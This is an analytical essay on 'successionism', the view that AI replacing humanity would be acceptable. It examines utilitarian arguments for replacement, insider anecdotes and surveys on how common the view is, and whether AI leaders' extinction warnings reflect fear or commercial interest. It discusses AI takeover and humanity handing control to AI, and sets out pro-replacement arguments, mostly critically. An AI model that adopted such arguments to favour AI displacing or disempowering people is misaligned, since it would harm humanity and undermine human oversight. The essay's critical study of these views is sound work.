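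Dividing limited resources to maximise total wellbeing can leave no humans at all. In an invented example, a human life uses 100 units of resources and contains 50 units of wellbeing, while an artificial life uses 10 and contains 80. Each unit of resources then produces half a unit of wellbeing when used for humans and eight units when used for artificial creatures. As long as those rates hold, every transfer of resources away from humans raises the total, so sharing the planet produces less wellbeing than replacing humans entirely.

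Robert Nozick described a similar case in 1974, a "utility monster" that gets so much more pleasure out of everything than we do that utilitarians would have to sacrifice us all to it. He took this as a reason to reject utilitarianism. A utilitarian can answer that our intuitions about monsters are unreliable, and that a being with a vastly better life than ours might seem monstrous only because we would be making the sacrifices.

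Others deny that we owe anything to creatures who don't exist yet, because if nobody makes them, there is nobody to feel deprived. In Jan Narveson's well-known formulation, we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This view blocks Shiller's argument, but anyone who uses it loses a common reason for wanting humanity to continue, which is that later generations would have good lives. They would need another reason to object if a last generation freely chose to have no children, which is the gentlest way to carry out Shiller's proposal.

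Anyone who wants to defend the AI race with Shiller's argument has to meet his condition that the sacrifice is small. Voluntary childlessness might meet it, at least for people who never wanted children. The early death of eight billion people would not, so his premise wouldn't support a company that knowingly risked killing everyone.

A more general utilitarian argument lies behind all three men's views. If what matters is how well lives go for those who live them, it shouldn't matter whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. Price's Cheerful Apocalyptics go further and treat the two as equally worthy "substrates" for consciousness. But the argument depends on the machines being conscious. A galaxy of machines that felt nothing would contain no wellbeing, and humans might die out before anyone discovered the mistake. Kulveit gives a related warning that replacement could irreversibly sacrifice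 all value. Even a utilitarian who thinks machine consciousness quite likely therefore has reason to wait, since a few centuries of study would be a short delay compared with the billions of years that a mistake could spoil.

### Caring about value in general

None of these positions is indifference. Shiller gives a human life the same weight as an equally happy artificial one, and he favours replacement because supporting a human takes more resources. Sutton told Patel that we should try to make the future good. By Faggella's standards, an AI that killed everyone and felt nothing would be a disaster, because it would not carry consciousness forward.

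Critics understandably find this no comfort. A successionist has considered our survival and decided that something else could outweigh it, much like a landlord who evicts a tenant to build a children's hospital. The tenant may respect him more than a landlord who forgot that she lived there, but she loses her home either way. She also has less hope of changing his mind by pointing out that people live in the building, because he has already taken that into account.

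Torres's complaint that nobody has asked the rest of humanity applies here too. Over drinks after the symposium, a biologist excitedly told Samuel about merging humans with AI and then taking the AI "off the leash" so it could direct its own evolution and ours. He said only a select group of people would make it through. Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists would probably have to get their way by force or trickery. Successionists who care about value in general still face this objection.

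Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses "successionism" more broadly. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) he means by it the attitude of someone who foresees that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts that. He lists six routes to this attitude:

- putting one's own goals, or one's tribe's, ahead of the effects on humanity
- fixing on a short-term goal at the expense of what happens afterwards
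- hating humanity
- thinking a transhumanist future worth the sacrifice
- romantic love for an AI
- thinking of AIs as humanity's children

People who arrive by the first two routes may well be indifferent, like the tobacco companies to which Critch compares the selfish ones, but Sutton and Faggella are not. Critch groups all these people together because they can cooperate without saying which kind they are. That makes sense for predicting what an industry will do, but it makes his numbers hard to use as a count of people who share Sutton's philosophy.

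### Guesses, gossip and guest lists

People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, as did people from think tanks that influence US policy. Samuel concludes that successionism "is not a fringe view". The guest list shows that staff at leading laboratories were interested enough in the idea to attend, but not that they agreed with it. Brad Carson, a former congressman, was there to say that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, the organizer, told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella had reason to overstate support for his view, but he still thought that successionists would be a minority almost anywhere else.

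Samuel's better evidence came from a researcher at one of the major AI companies. On the hotel balcony, he told her that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would in a sense live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." This shows that at least one such researcher was willing to say this to a reporter if she didn't name him. We don't know from this what he works on, whether the view affects his work, or how many of his colleagues would be shocked by it.

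Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for it, has spent decades among AI researchers. He told Price that such talk is common at their dinners and parties, and that some of them think people can't be trusted on the subject because a "mind virus" makes them favour humans over AI. He also said that the number who believe this is "small", but that they hold positions of great influence. The talk could be common even if few believe it, since a few talkative guests can dominate many dinners, and people will argue at a party for things they would never act on. The claim about influence is more alarming, but nobody can check it without names.

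Critch estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, already feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. This estimate is easy to confuse with his forecast that 1–10% of all humans will willingly tolerate an economy that squeezes people out until they are themselves dead and replaced.

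If "hundreds" means 300, his range for developers means between 3 and 30 people. That is enough to show that such developers exist, but not to estimate their share of the field, because Critch didn't pick his colleagues at random. He has worked on the danger of AI since about 2012, so people with strong opinions on human extinction would be more likely to seek him out. Colleagues who knew his views might also have kept quiet about theirs, which would bias the numbers the other way. Critch presents the numbers as an impression, but they are the closest anyone has come to a measurement.

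The writer Ruxandra Teslo opens *Handing over humanity* (2026) with an anonymous employee of a big AI laboratory who expected an AI, with luck a benevolent one, to end up ruling everybody. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that we might all die. He belongs in a different category from Samuel's cheerful researcher, because he describes a handover, in which people's authority over society's decisions passes to AI systems but human beings survive.

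Teslo has also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. She cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which proposes that humans are an "intermediary step" towards their successors. But she thinks successionism is uncommon, and says that most of the people she meets want humanity to survive. Much larger numbers circulate, but they are about support for handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, credits her with an estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Many people favour handover because they think it would keep humanity alive, so this estimate is not the share who want humanity gone.

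Together, these accounts are good evidence that successionists work in the industry and that some have worked at leading companies. Lanier, Teslo and Price all think they are a minority, and Price calls the position "niche". The accounts would fit a few per cent of AI developers holding this view, but they would also fit half a per cent, or considerably more than a few per cent if the taboo keeps people quiet.

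### What surveys ask

A survey could give better evidence than gossip, but the well-known ones don't measure how many people favour AI replacing humanity. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

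These answers don't measure approval. A researcher who dreads extinction and one who wants it could both answer 20%, and a successionist could answer 2%. The 2026 paper reports that the audience of a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event. That doesn't mean half of them wanted to die. The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, whereas Teslo's lab employee fears extinction most and regards disempowerment as a tolerable second best.

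No survey of AI researchers from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether human extinction would be acceptable if AI took our place. The nearest thing is a poll of the American public, described in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026). Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies present as success. 59% of respondents rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. The remaining 41% and 32% are not all enthusiasts, because polls like this also include people who are unsure. The poll can't show what AI researchers think of extinction, because the respondents were members of the public and the questions were about who should be in charge.

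A useful survey question for researchers would need to distinguish between kinds of replacement, because someone might accept a slow, voluntary succession by conscious AIs several centuries from now yet be appalled by a violent one in 2035. It should also ask whether respondents would do anything to bring the outcome about. A survey the size of Grace's, with 1,321 respondents, could tell the ends of Critch's range apart, since a view held by 1% would turn up about 13 times and a view held by 10% about 132 times. A result near 1% would be hard to interpret, because a few people in every hundred will tick almost any box by mistake or for fun, and their answers can't be told apart from sincere ones.

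### Inevitable, but not good

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the common attitude in the industry is resignation. In October 2026 he told an audience at Harvard about a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, not because they agree that it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he also said he despises this consensus and rejects "the forfeiture of human primacy". In November OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were Ball's own and not necessarily the company's.

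If Ball is right, most insiders predict the end of human control with regret, and critics who hear them as welcoming it have misunderstood. Teslo's lab employee fits this description exactly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the same attitude in *Being Against Handoverism*, where he writes that most AI companies and their leaders know that handing control to AI is "deeply unwanted" but have no better solution. Ball has an interest in making his industry look reluctant rather than sinister, but telling a Harvard audience that his colleagues have quietly given up on human control doesn't flatter them. Like Lanier's, his evidence is an insider's sense of what people around him think. It also concerns control, so it doesn't show how his colleagues would feel about extinction.

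Ball argues that the consensus is also mistaken. Five or ten years ago, he says, its adherents would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment and loss of human control than it has. This is a fair criticism of their timing, but it weakens their conclusion less, since the effects they predicted could still come later, and Ball concedes that he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, he said, many basic tenets of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

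Regret is also less reassuring from someone who is helping to build the thing he regrets. When a developer predicts that AI will replace humanity, he is doing more than making a forecast, and it is natural to ask why he doesn't stop. He may answer that others would carry on without him, and he could be right. Either way, believing that an outcome is inevitable makes it much easier to work on, and perhaps, after a while, to like.

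### Why the view might spread

Kulveit theorises that successionism spreads because it relieves mental discomfort. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end badly. They also want to think of themselves as good, feel sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, and don't want to end up on the wrong side of history. A story in which replacing humanity is a noble achievement and the builders are heroes removes all these discomforts at once.

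Kulveit finds existing material for such a story in contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the moral prestige of campaigns against prejudice, Moravec's phrase "mind children", and claims that history has only one direction. AI systems may add to this material, since some chatbot personas readily talk about human-AI partnership and cosmic evolution. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to the technology, and to grow as superintelligence approaches. But he also lists other ways to relieve it, such as believing that it is better if the good guys build AI or that the risk is not that high, and he says successionism is a less common result. His theory therefore gives no reason to expect that most AI builders are successionists.

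Explaining why people hold successionist beliefs doesn't show that those beliefs are false. Kulveit partly agrees. He sets the question of truth aside at the outset, but also says he thinks successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, and argues this briefly in an appendix. The same kind of explanation can be given for almost anyone's beliefs. People who fear that AI will kill everyone can feel flattered to be among the few who saw it coming, and humanists enjoy hearing that humans matter. If a comforting effect discredited a belief, it would discredit these two views as well as successionism.

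If such an explanation is right, and developers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, then the fact that some of them believe it, or that an audience in New York applauded it, is very little evidence that it is true. Shiller's argument doesn't rest on how many people like it, so anyone who wants to reject it still has to find the faulty step.

Kulveit's theory also doesn't account for everybody. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when nobody could have felt much guilt about being a few years from superintelligence. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining why the idea spreads, not where it came from. In that case, his theory predicts that successionism should be more common among people who build the most capable systems than among equally well-informed people who don't, and that it should have grown since the systems became powerful. Testing this would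 require a survey of researchers, which nobody seems to have run.

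## Commercial self-interest and the leaders' own account as rival explanations

Even if nobody in the industry is a successionist, AI leaders can have ordinary reasons to build superintelligence while talking about the end of the world. One is money. Another is the reason the leaders themselves give, which is that powerful AI will save many lives and that, since somebody is going to build it, it had better be somebody careful.

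### Talk of doom as marketing

In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard asks why three multibillionaires would agree that their own companies' products might be too dangerous. She suggests the calls may be hype to draw in investment, and points out that the people who profit from the AI boom would probably also profit from investment in AI safety. She also finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

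According to the marketing theory, warning that a machine could kill everyone is a way of advertising how powerful it is. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in September the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to advertise. Fear can also lead to rules that suit the company asking for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require its rivals to adopt tests and audits it already carries out.

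The warnings are an odd way to advertise, though. Airlines don't promote a new jet by giving the odds that it will kill the passengers. An investor who took the warnings literally would have to consider that they might not live to collect a return, so the warnings work as a boast only on people who believe AI is powerful but ignore the danger. Some people surely do. But if the warnings are a sales campaign, it has gone badly wrong. Lennard herself mentions that AI shares had fallen during the alarm, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the alarm by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

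This doesn't refute Lennard's main point, that such talk distracts from present harms, because that point isn't about motive. But if tech leaders benefit from the distraction, that is only weak evidence that they arranged it.

The warnings are also older than the companies. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. The industry cannot have invented the fear to sell products that didn't exist yet. An ambitious founder could still have found it useful, since OpenAI presented itself as the safer alternative to Google and needed donors and staff who would care about that. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad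 outcomes)*, complains that the subject is back in the news just as the share sales approach, but accepts that the same worry helped motivate many of the founders.

The companies with the most AI to sell have mostly played down fears about it, which is evidence that fear doesn't sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Zuckerberg evidently thought that warnings of doom were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to meet him in 2014 in the hope of getting him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

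A defender of the marketing theory could reply that fear benefits some firms more than others. Anthropic presents itself as the responsible laboratory, and a reputation for care is worth more when customers are frightened. That explanation is plausible for Amodei but fits Altman less well. Altman grew more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and said in November 2023 that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. By September 2026 he was telling Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Self-interest can explain the early warnings, the cheerful period and the return to warning, but only because the theory doesn't predict when each should be profitable.

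Self-interest explains why tech leaders build AI far more convincingly than it explains why they warn about it. Karpf cites an August report that Anthropic was expected to tell investors it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, a prospect that would appeal to people whatever they believed about humanity's future. But a leader can want that revenue, and keep expanding the business to get it, while sincerely worrying about the harm AI could do.

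### The leaders' own account

The best-known public warning is a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever all signed it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes the last three as the most cited living scientists in the field. Within a fortnight, an article in Salon (2023) objected that such statements distract from harm that AI companies had already caused. But Hinton had just left Google and Bengio was a university professor, so neither had a product to promote.

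The statement required very little of its signatories. It did not specify who should reduce the risk, how they should do it, or whether a company that believed in the risk should stop. An executive could sign it and approve a bigger model the same day without contradicting it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest argument that signing and building are consistent. Amodei says he has worked on AI for twelve years because it could dramatically improve human life, and that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He gives personal reasons for the hurry. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He argues that if careful companies refused to build AI, people would either lose these benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian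 powers.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) made a bolder claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the idea behind Anthropic is that a company run in the right way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. His mechanism is a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safe practices. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

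VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarizes what the journalist Kevin Roose has written and said about the three best-known laboratory heads. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb, and has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, who helped start the American bomb project because he feared Germany would build one first. Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory that developed AI, and to show the public the result only after solving the big problems. He is now competing hard in a race he didn't want. The article portrays Altman as a gifted salesman whose purpose is "the mystery". The leaders' account is therefore mainly Amodei's, though Hassabis's views are close to it, and it would be unwise to attribute it to every chief executive.

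Szilard is an awkward model because the fear of a rival was a sincere reason for starting the bomb project, but the work continued after that reason was gone. Germany never came close to building a bomb. When this became clear in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bombs on Japan instead.

"Someone else will build it" is a good reason to build only if a rival is likely to build it anyway, the rival is more dangerous, and the careful company's care makes up for how much its entry speeds up the race. The last condition is the most doubtful. OpenAI started partly as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more careful company still, so each attempt to make the race safer added a competitor. Amodei admits the difficulty, writing that the race to the top works best for whoever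 is in the lead and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Rivals can also use the same argument about one another, and they can't all be the most careful.

Bernard Williams imagined a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist, badly needs work and could have a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and push the research harder. Williams thought it far from obvious that George ought to accept. If George accepts to keep the keener man out, it would be unfair to call him indifferent to the people the weapons might kill. But someone watching him work couldn't tell him apart from the keener man, at least until someone proposed closing the laboratory, which George would have reason to support.

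### The odds they give

Insiders call their estimate of the chance of disaster "p(doom)". Scribner (2026) collected several of these estimates in *Here's how AI could kill us all* in September 2026. They appear here beside the figure Hubinger, of Anthropic, gave the same week.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", not further defined |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome |
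| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "doom", not further defined |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", not further defined |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

Scribner gives no figure for Altman or Hassabis. The numbers are also not directly comparable, because some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

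Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that a figure like 10% sounds scientific although no data support it. Hinton agrees that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers are therefore poor forecasts, but they are better evidence of what the people who give them believe. If a bus driver thinks there is a one-in-five chance that his brakes will fail and sets off with a full bus, he can't say afterwards that he thought the trip was safe, even if his estimate had no good basis.

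In his November essay, Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says builders and governments can make the risks very small with the right choices. He's right that the probability depends on what people do, but that makes the builders partly responsible for whatever risk remains, like a bus driver who could have had his brakes checked. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence doesn't contradict this, since a company can lack a plan without believing that no plan is possible. Still, it is hard to say what evidence would make Anthropic stop.

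### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon accepted most of this account but drew the opposite conclusion. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it operates under, without claiming it was fake. He also said that researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

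Coxon's charge against Anthropic in particular was that people there understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Anthropic makes the same argument for itself, but Coxon had stopped believing it. So the most widely read accusation ever made against the AI laboratories is one of recklessness, not indifference, since Coxon accuses frightened people of taking a risk they have no right to take.

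Leaving Anthropic cost Jacob Coxon money. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he gave up his shares. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, adds that his stock options would have vested two months later.

Coxon's critics made several objections, which don't fit together very well. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Accounts of his time at Anthropic vary, but he had been there a few months at most. That is a good reason to discount what he says about Anthropic's inner workings, but a weaker reason to discount what he says about OpenAI, where he had spent most of his three years. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*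 (Hamiel, 2026) calls the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous", and Hamiel thinks the industry's culture has distorted Coxon's judgment. If so, Coxon's fear is foolish but real, which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that it was all a publicity stunt.

That suspicion had some basis. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. Somebody had obviously briefed the press beforehand. But people who resign with a message usually do that, and it would be strange for a company to arrange for an employee to call it irresponsible shortly before selling its shares. The journalist Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon failed to say what anyone was supposed to do, but Coxon's sixth post did suggest that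 the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The resignation carried force because colleagues agreed with it. Besides Hubinger and Marks, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Anna Wang of Anthropic, who said Coxon's view was common among her peers there and at Google DeepMind, where she had previously worked. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no figure for literal extinction but called the pace "frankly terrifying". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

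Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, said that he and his colleagues were scared, not engaged in "galaxy brained marketing", and that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive. Zeteo asks whether they will still feel that way when the share sale brings in billions. The question is fair, but Thomas can't simply exchange his equity for better odds of survival. He could do what Coxon did, but he and Coxon disagree about whether that would improve anyone's chances.

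*AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) compares their choice to the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. People who think an institution is going wrong can leave, which frees them to speak, or stay and try to change it. Umoh adds that the longer someone takes part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to separate principle from a wish for absolution. Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but to have made opposite decisions, and someone who cared about human survival could have made either one.

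Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. The day before, he had published his own proposal, in which slowing down "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". To paddo, this shows that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control. But they also disagree about whether stopping is possible, and Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

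### A worked example

The fact that a company is building AI is weak evidence about its motives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds superintelligence, 15% if it abstains and a rival builds it instead, and 2% if all the companies slow down together. Suppose also that profits, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | The careful company's profit |
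|---|---|---|
| The careful company builds | 10% | 100 |
| It abstains and a rival builds | 15% | 0 |
| All slow down together | 2% | 60 |

A leader who cares only about human survival compares 10% with 15% and decides to build, and an indifferent leader makes the same decision after comparing 100 with 0. Their companies could behave identically for years, so a critic who took building as proof of indifference would be wrong about the first leader.

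Now suppose they are offered a joint slowdown in which each company can check that the others are complying. The leader who cares about survival accepts because 2% is better than 10%, while the indifferent leader refuses because 60 is less than 100.

Real offers are harder to interpret. A slowdown that froze the companies in their present order might be worth more to the leading company than continuing to race, and a leader indifferent to humanity's survival would then gladly agree to it. Karpf's complaint therefore matters, because enthusiasm for a slowdown is weak evidence of a leader's motives if the slowdown would also help the company. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but at that stage a favourable response required no sacrifice from them.

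A refusal can also be innocent if rivals are likely enough to cheat. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival breaks the agreement and builds alone, which brings back the 15% risk. The overall risk is then halfway between 2% and 15%, or 8.5%, which is still lower than the 10% risk from refusing. A leader who cared only about survival would refuse here only if the chance of cheating were above about 62%.

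A leader who cares about people might also refuse a slowdown because people would die waiting for AI's benefits. Suppose AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year. A five-year slowdown would then mean 100 million more deaths. But if it cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, it would save, on average, 8% of eight billion people, or 640 million, so it would be worthwhile even if it lasted three decades. If it cut the risk only from 10% to 9.5%, it would save 40 million on average, and someone who counted every life equally would reject the five-year slowdown. Amodei's hope of curing diseases is therefore a good reason to refuse a slowdown only if the slowdown would do little to reduce the risk.

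The first comparison is also fragile, because it assumes that a rival is certain to build if the careful company doesn't. If the rival has only a 60% chance of succeeding, abstaining carries a 9% risk, and a leader who cares only about survival should stay out. Building is the safer choice only if the rival's chance is above two-thirds. Nobody can measure that chance, and the person estimating it usually wants to build. A leader who sincerely overestimates it could do as much damage as one who doesn't care.

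### What each explanation has to explain away

Commercial self-interest does not easily explain why some people warned before there was anything to sell, or why others gave up money to warn. Nor does it easily explain why staff would talk about human extinction just before a share sale from which many of them stood to profit. The staff were most likely frightened, though greed can still explain the company's behaviour.

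The leaders' account does not easily explain how hard they compete. If the aim is to make the race safer, it is not obvious why Anthropic would also want to win it, sell shares to the public and ask for rules so close to its existing practices. Amodei can answer that only a leading company has much influence over the others, and that staying in the lead takes a lot of capital. That answer is coherent, but it would justify nearly any commercial decision the company made.

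Indifference easily explains the competition among AI developers, but it doesn't explain their history well, because an indifferent person had little reason to spend 2016 studying how AI might go wrong. Today's warnings are weaker evidence against the accusation, since an indifferent executive may say whatever is useful at the time.

These explanations conflict less than their supporters suppose, because one person can have several motives. Karpf thinks that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he isn't worried enough to delay going public. If Karpf is right, Amodei cares about human survival but gives it too little weight. That is not indifference as defined here, though it could be just as dangerous. People in the same company can also have different motives. Its researchers may be afraid, its investors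 may want a return, and its chief executive has to keep both groups.

Kant's example of a shopkeeper shows why it is hard to tell principle from self-interest. The shopkeeper charges a child the same price as everyone else. He may do it because it is right or because a reputation for honesty is good for trade, and as long as honesty is profitable, nobody can tell which, perhaps not even him. One would have to see what he does when cheating is more profitable. Amodei says that Anthropic has faced such choices, and that at many points it gave up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

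## How much a statement can show about a motive

Amodei would have reason to say that Anthropic gave up revenue for its mission whether or not it did. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether they are true or false. "I care about humanity" is cheap talk. A listener can sometimes learn something from such statements, but how much depends on what the speaker gains from being believed.

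Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with an imaginary job applicant, Sally, who knows how able she is, and a company, Rayco, which could give her a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. If the demanding job pays more and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, she will say she is able whether or not she is, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

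A tech leader who talks to the public about human survival is mostly in Sally's second position. Almost anyone who runs an AI company wants the public to think they care about it, whether or not they do, so their saying so is weak evidence either way. Because people who care also say such things, the words are little evidence of hypocrisy, though some critics treat them as a sign of it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that speakers who want to exaggerate only somewhat can still convey the truth, but only vaguely. Suppose that a scale from 0 to 1 measures how much weight a leader gives to human survival, that every value is equally likely at first, and that he wants listeners to place him 0.1 higher than he really is. Precise claims won't work, because listeners would discount them and he would inflate them further. But two vague messages can work. Leaders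 below 0.3 say "I don't think about it much" and leaders above 0.3 say "it matters a lot to me". Listeners who understand this place each group at its average, 0.15 for the first and 0.65 for the second. A leader at exactly 0.3 wants to be placed at 0.4, which is equally far from both figures, so he has no preference between the messages. Leaders below him prefer the first message and leaders above him prefer the second, so nobody gains by lying. If leaders wanted to seem at least 0.25 higher than they are, their words would carry no information.

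Most chief executives probably want to seem to care a good deal more about humanity's survival than they do. Their statements may be more informative on other subjects, such as how fast their models are improving, if they too would suffer from governments being unprepared.

Farrell and Rabin show that ignoring everything a speaker says is always consistent with rationality, but they call it absurd among people who share a language. In practice, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" The answer often depends on the audience. A tech founder has reason to sound worried when he is recruiting safety researchers and unstoppable when he is raising money. A remark is better evidence of his motives if it doesn't please anyone whose support he needs. For the same reason, a less guarded source such as a diary can be better evidence than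 an interview.

American courts apply a similar idea. They usually exclude hearsay, but can admit a statement so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. A chief executive who said that human extinction wouldn't bother him would alarm his customers, his staff and several governments, so it would be sensible to take him seriously. But a shocking remark isn't against everyone's interest. Authors, podcast guests and founders of movements need attention, and appalling remarks attract more of it than decent ones. Effective accelerationism was looking for followers when the movement said on its early website that it had no affinity for biological humans, and the outrage may have helped it recruit them.

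### When actions say more

A *costly signal* is an act that requires a much greater sacrifice from someone who lacks the claimed motive than from someone who has it. The economist Michael Spence's best-known example is education. Completing a course can show an employer that a worker is able if less able workers would find it too hard to be worth taking.

An action reveals a leader's motive only if it is a greater sacrifice for an indifferent leader than for one who cares. A safety advertisement that costs ten million dollars costs an indifferent company as much as a caring one, so it shows only that the company could afford it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model for extra tests loses 80 units of profit and earns a reputation for care worth 60. An indifferent leader would end up 20 worse off by delaying, so he releases the model on time. A leader who cares also values the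 reduction in danger, say at 50, so he would end up 30 better off by delaying, and in this example his decision to delay reveals his motive.

If the reputation were worth 90, both leaders would delay, so the delay wouldn't show which one cares. Neither would delay if it were worth nothing, since even the leader who cares would lose 80 to gain 50. A well-rewarded sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of concern, and a leader who makes no sacrifice may still care. Judging whether an AI company's restraint is a costly signal requires knowing what the company gave up and what it got in return.

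### The arithmetic of a chosen quotation

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a remark should change a reader's mind. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Here, the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a certain leader is indifferent to human survival, divided by how probable it is if that leader is not indifferent.

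Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that a leader is indifferent to humanity's survival, which means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that indifferent leaders say something chilling in 5% of their public statements, and that leaders who care do so in 2%, because they too make bad jokes, speak loosely and discuss grim hypotheticals. These numbers are invented. If the reader picks one of the leader's statements at random and it is chilling, the likelihood ratio is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5. The odds become 2.5 to 9, a probability of about 22%. The reader should be more suspicious than before but still think the leader probably cares.

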